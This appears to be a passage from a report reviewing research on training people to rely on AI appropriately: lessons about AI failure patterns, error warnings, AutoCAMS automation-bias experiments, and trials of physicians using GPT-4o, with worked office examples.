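Fifty participants took a lesson with nine examples, each from a different topic. For each one, they answered a question, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw two related examples and a list of words typical of that group of examples, and wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI. Their rules stayed on the screen during a test of 15 more questions. Another 50 participants took a simpler lesson that highlighted important words but left out the related examples. The last 50 had no lesson but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

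Of the 50 participants in the full lesson, 25 wrote down the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of its topic. For example, one decided that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about a particular group of people, such as musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. After the simpler lesson, only 14 of 50 wrote down the right rules. Real systems rarely fail on whole topics and succeed on all others, so their patterns are probably harder to learn.

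The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. Participants averaged 58.2 after the full lesson and 57.6 without a lesson, so the lesson had no clear overall benefit, although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Participants who learned the right rules from the lesson averaged 62.8, while those who took the same lesson but wrote wrong rules averaged 53.5. That gap doesn't prove the rules helped, because people who read carefully enough to discover the pattern are probably also better at answering questions about a passage.

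Even participants with the right rules did not follow them consistently. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so someone who handed it questions at random would have scored about 47 on the ones handed over. Someone who handed over only questions on topics where the AI was reliable would have scored close to 100. Participants with the right rules scored 53.4. They had written down where the AI failed and could still see their notes, yet they let it answer many questions on those topics, perhaps partly because pressing the button was less work than reading the passage.

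### Warnings at the moment of decision

Cabrera and colleagues showed each warning beside the case it applied to, so participants did not have to remember anything. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had a simulated AI and 25 had the same AI with warnings.

Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups, such as very short reviews and reviews full of exclamation marks. The warnings appeared on those 10 items and described how accurate the AI was on that type of item or which two categories it tended to confuse.

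On both reviews and birds, people who had the AI with warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings. The second comparison shows what the warnings added. On satellite images, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. People working alone already got about 90% right, so there was little for an AI or a warning to improve.

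The warnings did help people identify two similar species of woodpecker. People who used the AI without warnings identified these birds less accurately than people without the AI, and the warnings removed that disadvantage. A reader warned that the AI confuses two species also knows which other answer to consider.

The warnings made no significant difference on the reviews that carried them. This is surprising because every review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right on 80%. Participants could have improved their scores by reversing the AI's answer, without any skill at judging reviews. The researchers think participants knew the AI was likely to be wrong but did not know whether to override it. An office warning should therefore probably include what to do, such as "choose the code yourself", as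 well as the error rate.

Participants who received warnings rated the AI about as trustworthy and helpful as those who did not. The researchers had expected warnings to raise the ratings, because an earlier study had found that an AI's observed accuracy affects how much people trust it.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested the whole procedure with real AI systems. Their method looks for mistakes in how people use the AI as well as mistakes the AI makes. They first recorded when untrained people relied on the AI, then searched for groups of cases where those habits led to wrong answers. This avoids teaching people to distrust the AI on tasks where they already ignore it. It can also reveal tasks where they should rely on it more.

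The software represents each photograph or question as a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together, and looks for useful groups among them. A language model then drafts a description of each group and revises it after seeing counterexamples. One group contained photographs of empty highways at night. The model first described the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic. The software then found a photograph of a busy city street at night, which matched the description but did not belong to the group. After two revisions, the model described a clear, uncongested highway.

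Each lesson covered one group of examples. Participants judged one example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the group, with advice to use or ignore the AI, and could look through other examples. At the end they repeated any lessons they had got wrong. Everyone in the experiment, including people who had no lessons, first saw a summary of the AI's accuracy overall and on certain types of case.

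The researchers tried this on two tasks, with 50 people in each condition. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the other, they answered questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
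| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI after lessons, with on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the photographs, people who took the lessons were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than people who had the AI without lessons, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph compared with 7.8. They used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases compared with 16.5%, so learning about its errors did not make them more suspicious of it overall.

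It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised on examples with feedback but never saw descriptions of the patterns, and scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than people without lessons, which the researchers take as a sign that the gain wasn't only due to practice. But the full lessons beat practice alone by just 2.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so some of the benefit may have come from practice and feedback.

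The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. On-screen advice without lessons seemed to make people less accurate, although this result was not statistically significant after correction. The researchers suggest two reasons why the lessons failed. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so people had little to gain from rejecting its answers. It also gave a short explanation with each answer and sometimes responded that it could not answer, so people already had reason to be careful.

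### Whether software can find the patterns

Stringham and colleagues investigated other possible reasons why the exam lessons failed, including that GPT-3.5's errors formed no patterns worth teaching. To test this, they grouped questions by existing labels, such as exam subject, and counted the groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5.

GPT-3.5 reached that threshold in all five mathematics subjects and in two health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions. In MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled with 49 skills, the researchers found five groups for GPT-3.5, covering 37.6% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, covering 11.2%.

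There were patterns to teach, but most errors on the school problems fell outside them. Someone who had learned all five of GPT-3.5's patterns would have had no warning about 62% of its errors. The number of patterns may be slightly too low, because the researchers left out one skill with an accuracy of 0% to avoid distorting the analysis. It would be very useful to teach staff about a skill on which a model always fails.

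A second possible reason was that the software had described the patterns badly. The researchers compared four ways of finding patterns, including the method from the 2023 experiment. The simplest was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Another language model rated how closely the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings agreed well with a human judge's. The researchers considered descriptions rated 4 detailed enough to be useful, while those rated 3 often left out something important and could mislead people.

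Given only the questions, the simple method averaged between 2.86 and 4.47 across seven combinations of model and question set. The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25. For errors in abstract algebra, the simple method's description included field extensions and cyclic groups, which a mathematics student would recognise. The 2023 method's description, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", could apply to almost any hard question.

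These ratings favour the simple method but don't show that it is ready to use in training. Its highest average came from the mathematics exam questions, where every subject counted as a failure pattern, so a description could score well by naming almost any branch of mathematics. A method also lost no points for inventing patterns. In an office, a false pattern would lead staff to reject good output. But the simple method is easy to try. A company could give a chat assistant its 100 wrongly coded invoices, ask what they have in common, and check each suggestion on new invoices.

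### Twenty people and the same questions twice

Stringham and colleagues also argued that the 2023 experiment was wrong to measure correct final answers, because these depend both on people's ability to answer exam questions and on their knowledge of the AI. The researchers proposed asking people to predict when the AI would fail.

The researchers recruited 20 people and gave each 20 exam questions. For every question, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and explained why. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and answered the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009), and the effect size was large by the usual convention (Cohen's d = 0.88). The average gain was 20 percentage points among people without graduate training in computer science and 11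 points among those with it.

The gains varied a lot between subjects, and in four subjects people got worse:

| Type of question | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
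| Questions that fitted no description | 0% | 63% |

The descriptions did not mention any of the four subjects in which people got worse. The researchers think participants applied lessons about other subjects to these four. For example, participants had learned that the AI did well on sociology, and may have assumed it would also do well on moral scenarios. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons, but on only 3 afterwards. A warning about calculations may also have made them too pessimistic about statistics and machine learning. An accounts clerk who learns that the assistant handles invoices well could make the same mistake by assuming that it handles credit notes well too.

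The experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how much participants would have improved just by seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited through their own contacts. An earlier pilot on a paid recruitment website had produced many answers that were careless or showed that people had misunderstood the task. Office staff may also be less patient with the instructions than the participants in the main experiment were.

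More seriously, the scores may measure how well people learned the guidelines rather than how well they predicted the AI's actual errors. According to a caption in the paper, the researchers judged answers by whether they were correct "based on the onboarding". The difference matters because the guidelines came from the 2023 method, which Stringham and colleagues themselves found to produce weak descriptions.

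Five of each participant's 20 questions were designed to fit none of the descriptions, and participants were supposed to recognise this. Nobody could do so before seeing the descriptions, which would explain why the score on these questions started at 0%. If these questions counted towards the overall result, their rise to 63% would by itself add about 16 percentage points to the average score, which is about as large as the whole reported improvement.

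The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people can learn descriptions of an AI's failures, but weak evidence that they can use them to predict new ones. It also doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because people may learn the guidelines and still give no more correct answers than before. A stronger test would give a control group a different lesson of the same length, then test both groups on new questions and compare their predictions with what the AI got wrong.

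### Knowing the AI is wrong but not the answer

A person who correctly expects the AI to fail may be unable to do the task without it. Stringham and colleagues do not say what such a person should do. In the 2023 experiment, people working alone answered 52.8% of the exam questions correctly. On a subject where GPT-3.5 was right half the time, many of them would have done no better by ignoring its answers.

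In the invoice example, the assistant codes 30 of the 60 credit notes correctly. If experienced clerks get 48 right on their own, the guideline to code credit notes themselves produces 18 more correct codes. But if new clerks get only 24 right, the same guideline leads to six more mistakes. Both groups could score perfectly on a test of whether they know the assistant is bad at credit notes. An employer should therefore find out how well staff do a task alone before telling them to stop using the AI for it.

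If staff can't do the task alone, the guideline has to include another way to get it done. New clerks could send credit notes to a senior colleague or look up the original invoice and copy its code. A manager who can't read German gains little from knowing that a translation tool makes mistakes in German contracts, unless she also knows which translator to call. This help takes time and money, so it makes sense to reserve it for patterns with a high error ratio or serious consequences.

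### Fewer patterns in better models

On the same school problems, GPT-4o had one group of errors worth teaching and GPT-3.5 had five. This suggests that better models may leave staff fewer error patterns to learn, but the trend isn't consistent. Stringham and colleagues also tested three models that Anthropic released in 2024. The strongest, Claude 3 Opus, had four groups. The other two, Sonnet and Haiku, had seven each, more than GPT-3.5, although both were newer and generally better at mathematics. As of late 2026, all of these models are old, so the numbers may not apply to the assistants staff use now.

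A better model can also make fewer errors without spreading them more evenly. Suppose an update to the invoice assistant cuts its errors from 100 to 20 per 1,000 invoices, and 6 of those 20 are among the 60 credit notes. Coverage is still 30%, but the error ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.11. Under Stringham and colleagues' threshold, credit notes would no longer count as a pattern worth teaching, even though the assistant still gets them wrong far more often than other invoices.

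Following the old guideline would also be a poor use of time. Staff would code 60 credit notes by hand to prevent 6 errors, when the same work once prevented up to 30. A quick check of the assistant's code would make more sense, but staff would find it harder to keep doing because nine out of ten checks would find nothing wrong.

Rare errors are also harder to find. Before the update, the company could collect 100 errors by testing 1,000 invoices. It would now need 5,000, and somebody would have to confirm the correct code for each. A small firm may not have that many invoices. It could test only the kinds it already suspects, but it would then probably miss patterns nobody had thought of.

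Users may also give a better model larger jobs, as Mittal and colleagues suggest users did with agents. If the company next asks its assistant to match payments to contracts, the test on past invoices can't show what the assistant will get wrong.

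## Warning staff about errors and letting them experience errors

An employer that lacks the resources to search for failure patterns has two simpler options. It can warn staff that the tool makes mistakes, which takes one sentence on a slide. It can also let them encounter some mistakes during practice, which takes hours and requires someone to prepare the mistakes. Researchers have tested both, though mostly on students and with systems much simpler than a chat assistant. Experiencing a failure made people better at catching the next one of the same kind. Warnings had smaller and less consistent effects.

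### A simulated spacecraft

Much of the evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used it in a series of experiments. Five subsystems normally run by themselves to keep the oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions in the cabin within a safe range. Occasionally a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve or a sensor that gives false readings.

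The participant acts as the operator and has an automated aid. When the aid detects a fault, it raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked oxygen valve. Most versions of the aid also list the steps for dealing with the fault. The operator orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is correct. Meanwhile, two other jobs compete for the operator's attention: writing down a gas reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appears.

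Operators can always check the aid's work. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph shows its reading for ten seconds. If operators check readings while no alarm is on, they can find a fault that the aid has missed. Once the aid has named a fault, they can check a few particular readings to see whether it is right. The researchers record every click, so they know what each person looked at before deciding. They count a fault that goes unnoticed without an alarm as an omission error, and a wrong repair ordered on the aid's advice as a commission error.

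### Missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports results for 23 engineering students, excluding a 24th who had ignored the instructions for finding faults. On the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use the diagnostic aid. The researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should check the system themselves.

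The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the students, but for the other half it raised no alarm for two of them. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute round the experimenter told them how they had done, so anyone who overlooked a fault found out about it.

The test followed on the same day and lasted 100 minutes. The aid dealt correctly with nine faults and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice this fault before a reading had gone far outside its safe range, compared with 18.2% of those who had also experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so two of the 23 seem to be missing from the comparison. The groups were small, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01).

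The click records suggest that the training helped by getting students to check the readings more often. In the two minutes before a fault, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute, and the others opened about 14. These figures are from the first nine faults, when the aid was still working perfectly and gave no one a new reason to check.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups hardly differed. The failure rate was 22.2% among students who had received only the warning and 18.2% among the rest. By then, the warning-only group had also experienced a missed alarm, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from the training. Staff would probably learn from their first real missed alarm too, but in an office they might miss a contract deadline as a result.

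### Why each kind of failure needs practice

The last fault in the test had not appeared in training. The aid raised the alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of students ordered the repair it recommended. Students who had experienced missed alarms were about as likely to do this as those who had not. They had also checked the aid's earlier diagnoses no more thoroughly. On average, students in both groups opened about 60% of the readings that would have helped them verify a diagnosis.

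The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. So checking habits mattered, but practice with missed alarms had not changed the habit students needed to catch the wrong diagnosis.

An earlier experiment in the same laboratory had the opposite result. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, the aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training. These students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that the aid could fail. They did not look at the readings more often when no alarm was on, but this finding is less certain because it came from an exploratory analysis.

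| Failure met in training | Looking for faults when no alarm is on | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | More | No clear change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No clear change | More |

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. For example, software might flag expense claims that break a company's rules and suggest which rule each one breaks. A clerk who has seen it miss a forbidden first-class ticket may start reading the claims it did not flag. But she may still believe the software when it wrongly suggests that a two-night hotel bill exceeds the nightly limit, so she needs to practise with both kinds of mistake.

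The students' behaviour was fairly sensible. The aid's diagnoses had all been correct in training, so its missed alarms gave them little reason to doubt the diagnoses. The researchers think people should be able to tell a tool's reliable functions from its unreliable ones, because calibrated trust depends on it. But people don't always make this distinction. The paper cites an older experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust of one function spread to others.

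This result is harder to apply to a chat assistant, which doesn't have separate functions for alarms and diagnoses. We can't tell from the AutoCAMS experiments whether an employee who has caught the assistant inventing a reference will become more careful with its arithmetic. It is safer to assume that she won't, and to include both kinds of mistake in her practice.

### Looking at the data without taking it in

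Even a person who checks everything can follow wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two further AutoCAMS experiments. The first divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, the second had an aid that only diagnosed faults, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

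The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The rate ranged from 36% to 50% depending on the aid, but the differences were not statistically significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The click records show that 11 of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so these 11 had not stopped checking. The readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis, and the students had passed a test on how to interpret them.

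Students who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit, while students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues call the second group's behavior "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. They did not consider the timing data conclusive, so they tested the idea directly in their second experiment.

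This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Of 88 students, 11 accepted it. Six of these had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but four could not correctly say what the readings had shown. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much too low. Only one student knew that the data contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

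These are small numbers, but the same problem could arise in an office. A paralegal may open each case that an AI assistant cites, glance at the first page and close it. If her firm records which documents she opened or asks her to tick a box, her check will look complete. The firm would learn more by asking her to write down the sentence in each case that supports the claim, because she would have to read the case to find it.

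Students also skipped more of the check when it was harder. In the first experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid did the whole repair skipped the most steps on these harder checks. Practice with failures may therefore work less well if the check is slow or complicated.

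Despite this, the aids made students more accurate overall. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly all faults correctly when it was right, while students working alone diagnosed 91% correctly. Even with the aid's wrong diagnosis counted as one fault in 19, students with an aid were right about 98% of the time. At the same rates, students would do better without the aid only if it were wrong on more than about one fault in five. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably become more suspicious of an aid that failed so often, and some wrong repairs do more harm than others.

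### One early failure

The second experiment also tested the effect of experiencing a single error. All 88 students used the aid that carried out the whole repair. For half of them, its first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then made either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that the researchers used to test all the students.

| Correct diagnoses before the test | Followed wrong advice: no earlier failure | Followed wrong advice: one earlier failure |
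|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One earlier failure cut commission errors by more than three quarters. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.03), but it would not have been if a third student with an earlier failure had followed the wrong advice. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, also reports the result, but it describes the same 88 students and so doesn't confirm the finding independently.

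The researchers had expected a long run of correct diagnoses to make students careless, but it had no significant effect. The two errors among students who had experienced an earlier failure both came after the longer run. That could be an early sign that the lesson was wearing off, but two errors are far too few to tell.

Trust and checking changed differently over the session. In the two groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen no failure trusted it more and more over the first three half-hour blocks, until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end and their ratings fell sharply. Students who saw a failure at the start lost trust at once and regained it slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses.

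Students who experienced the early failure did not check less as their trust recovered. Throughout the session, they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. A survey of their trust at the end of the session would have suggested that the lesson had worn off, even though they were still checking almost everything.

The extra checking seems modest for such a large drop in errors. These students may also have read the data more attentively, which a count of clicks can't show. However, Manzey and colleagues did not find that the students took longer to respond to the aid, so the explanation remains uncertain.

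### What a warning does by itself

All the AutoCAMS students received a warning, so those experiments can show what experience adds to a warning but not whether the warning itself helped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. People make few mistakes on this task on their own.

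In the first phase, a simulated AI system labelled each of 60 pictures as positive or negative, and participants could follow the label or ignore it. The system was wrong on ten pictures, all with the same mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. The second phase tested whether participants would keep making the AI's mistake when they judged 25 pictures without it.

In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The second experiment, with 198 people from a recruitment website, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this warning with 243 people and added a group that received the warning but no help from the AI.

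| Experiment and group | Errors on the pictures the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind of picture after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

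In the first experiment, students who knew about the 20% error rate followed wrong advice significantly less often than students who were given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI phase. By then, students who were given no figure were following the AI more than they had at the start, and the others were not. The paper recommends that developers publish the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. The results favor the error rate, but the difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant and could easily be chance.

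The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while people had the AI's advice. They got 32% of the affected pictures wrong, compared with 4% for people without the AI.

The warning may still have helped after the AI was off, but this experiment is weak evidence that it did. Vicente and Matute argue for a lasting benefit because, at that point, people who had received the warning did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while people without the warning did. That comparison is indirect, and the direct one, between people with and without the warning, showed no significant difference (15% and 24%).

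Warnings also did not stop people from extending the AI's mistake to new cases. The second phase included pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. In the first two experiments, people given a warning or an error rate were about as likely as the others to classify these pictures in the direction of the AI's mistake.

### Errors that people notice and still follow

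The results on warnings seem to conflict with the results on experience. Everyone who used the AI in the tissue experiments saw ten wrong recommendations, so they should have learned to be careful even without a warning. In the third experiment, over 80% of those who had the AI's help said they had noticed mistakes. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. But they still followed roughly a third of its wrong advice.

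In the first experiment, the students given no figure estimated the error rate most accurately, at 22.3%, but followed wrong advice most often. It seems that people can know roughly how often a system fails and still not act on that knowledge when a particular recommendation is wrong.

Differences in feedback may explain the conflict. In AutoCAMS, the alarm stays red after a wrong repair, and the student has to control the system by hand until it is fixed. The student learns that the aid was wrong and spends a minute or more dealing with the consequences. Vicente and Matute describe feedback only for the practice rounds before the main task. In the main task, a participant who accepted a wrong label moved on to the next picture. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that feedback made the difference.

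Office work is often closer to the pictures than to the spacecraft, because errors can go unnoticed. If a marketing assistant copies a wrong sales figure from an AI summary into a presentation, nothing alerts her. She may never hear about the error, or a colleague may correct it months later without telling her where it came from. People may therefore encounter many errors in ordinary use of a tool and learn little from them. In training, trainers need to show trainees which mistakes they accepted and how they could have spotted them.

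### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote it, also worked on all the AutoCAMS experiments described here. Yet in those experiments, students who had experienced missed alarms in training made fewer omission errors, and students who had experienced an early wrong diagnosis made fewer commission errors.

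The claim is reasonable if "prevent" means eliminate. Some students who had already experienced a failure still missed the next one, and practice with missed alarms did not help with wrong diagnoses. But the claim does not mean that training is useless. Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest that employers consider including failures in training, so they evidently see no contradiction.

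The claim is stronger for instructions alone. In the first of the two 2012 experiments, 18 of 42 students followed a wrong diagnosis after the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis. Warnings did slightly better in the tissue experiments, helping in two out of three. Other research is also mixed. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people knew the AI's limitations and possible sources of error but still followed its wrong recommendations.

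Warning staff about errors takes little effort, so an employer might as well do it, provided that nobody treats the warning as a safeguard. A manager who has sent one out may consider the problem solved and drop a second check that was catching mistakes.

### Whether people abandon a tool after seeing it fail

Showing staff a tool's mistakes could also discourage them from using it when it would help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this problem algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to let their pay depend on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Vicente and Matute mention the same risk when discussing bad first impressions, which in some studies made people less likely to follow an AI system's advice.

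Seeing errors doesn't always make people averse to an algorithm. Later research suggests that their reaction depends on what choices they have. In 2018, the same three researchers reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Vicente and Matute also cite several studies, including one by Logg and colleagues from 2019, as evidence that people tend to rely too much on algorithms' advice.

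The people in the 2015 experiments had to choose between the model and a human forecaster. An AutoCAMS operator can also use the aid's diagnosis and check it. Students who experienced an early failure trusted the aid less for a while, but they kept using it and checked slightly more. Office staff can usually check a tool's output too, so they may be less likely to abandon the tool entirely, especially if they know a quick way to check it.

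However, these experiments are better at detecting over-reliance than under-reliance. Manzey and colleagues do not report how often students who had experienced a failure rejected a correct diagnosis. In the tissue experiments, warnings did not increase errors on pictures the AI got right, but the task was so easy that a person could ignore the AI and still get nearly everything right. On a harder task, someone who ignored the AI would lose the benefit of its correct answers.

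Warnings can also cause unjustified distrust. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. Vicente and Matute recommend matching the warning to the system's real accuracy. The match was only rough in their own first experiment, where the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time and the warning gave a figure of 20%.

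### From the experiments to office training

The evidence for practising with failures is encouraging but narrow. All the AutoCAMS experiments come from one research group in Berlin, and each analysis included between 23 and 88 engineering students. The students experienced the failures only hours before the test. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces, people's habits with a system develop over months or years. We can't tell from a two-hour session whether staff will still check carefully months after a course.

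A language model's errors can also be harder to check. The AutoCAMS aid gives one short diagnosis, which a trained operator can usually verify with two to four readings. A chat assistant may produce a page of fluent text with one wrong sentence, and the evidence against it may be in a document the user doesn't have. The students had also spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand. An employee who uses an assistant because she can't do the task herself may learn from practice that it makes mistakes, but not how to recognise them.

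An employer can still copy the main features of the experiments. For the expenses software, a practice session might have four steps:

1. Clerks check ten old claims by hand, so that they know what a correct decision looks like.
2. They check 20 more with the software. The trainer has chosen claims for which it missed two breaches and named the wrong rule twice, but doesn't say which ones.
3. The trainer shows each clerk the errors they accepted and the line in the claim that would have revealed each one. The trainer also points out any correct suggestions they rejected.
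4. The clerks repeat the exercise with new claims and different errors, and the trainer compares both kinds of mistake with the first round.

The trainer should use real mistakes from the company's own records where possible, since invented ones may be easier to spot or may never occur in practice. In the exercise, the software is wrong on 4 of the 20 claims. If its usual error rate is one claim in 50, clerks who judge it by the exercise will think it fails ten times as often as it does. The trainer should tell them the true rate before they go back to work, and explain that the exercise included so many errors because, at the usual rate, they would have to process about 200 claims to see four errors.

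## What AI literacy courses change

An AI literacy course explains in general terms how AI works, what it does well and badly, and how to check its output. One course can therefore serve a whole company, whereas a practice session for the expenses software would teach clerks about only that program. To find out what a course changes, researchers have to compare people who took it with similar people who did not, and few have done this. Two trials from Pakistan cannot show the effect of training because every doctor in them had taken a course, although commentators have treated them as evidence about it. The experiments that did vary the teaching used lessons much shorter than a real course, and their results are mixed.

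A randomised trial measures the effect of whatever the researchers assigned at random. Suppose a firm sends all 40 employees on a course and then gives a chat assistant to a random half. If that half writes better reports, the firm learns that the assistant helps people who took the course. It can't tell whether the course helped, because every employee took it.

### Two trials of trained doctors

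Researchers led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran both Pakistani trials. For *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, they recruited 60 physicians who had trained in using language models and gave them 75 minutes to work through up to six written patient cases. All the physicians could use conventional reference sources, and the researchers chose at random who could also consult GPT-4o, one of the models then behind ChatGPT.

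According to the trial's public registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top choice and sensible next steps. Doctors who could use GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. A LUMS article about the version published in *Nature Health* reports the same scores, rounded to 71% and 43%.

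The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how much doctors would be misled by wrong advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output. For each of six cases, they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o or ignore it. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unmodified, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three. According to Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which reproduces the registry entry, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

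| | Access trial | Flawed-advice trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who completed it | 58 | 44 |
| Doctors with AI training | All | All |
| What the researchers randomised | Access to GPT-4o | Errors in GPT-4o's advice |
| Average scores | 71.4% with GPT-4o, 42.6% without | 73.3% with errors in three cases, 84.9% without |
| Adjusted difference | 27.5 points higher with access | 14.0 points lower with errors |
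| 95% confidence interval | 22.8 to 32.2 points | 8.3 to 19.7 points |

The 14 points are an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. The effect was probably larger still for doctors who read the flawed advice, since the average includes participants who didn't. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

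Automation bias therefore persisted after 20 hours of training, but nobody knows how strong it would have been without the course. The course prevented a lot of mistakes if untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, but it made doctors too trusting if untrained doctors would have lost only 5. Sánchez also points out in his review that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

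The trial also doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none, since both groups had the AI. Comparing the 73.3% with the 42.6% that doctors scored without AI in the access trial wouldn't settle whether flawed advice helps, because the two trials tested different doctors and may have used different cases.

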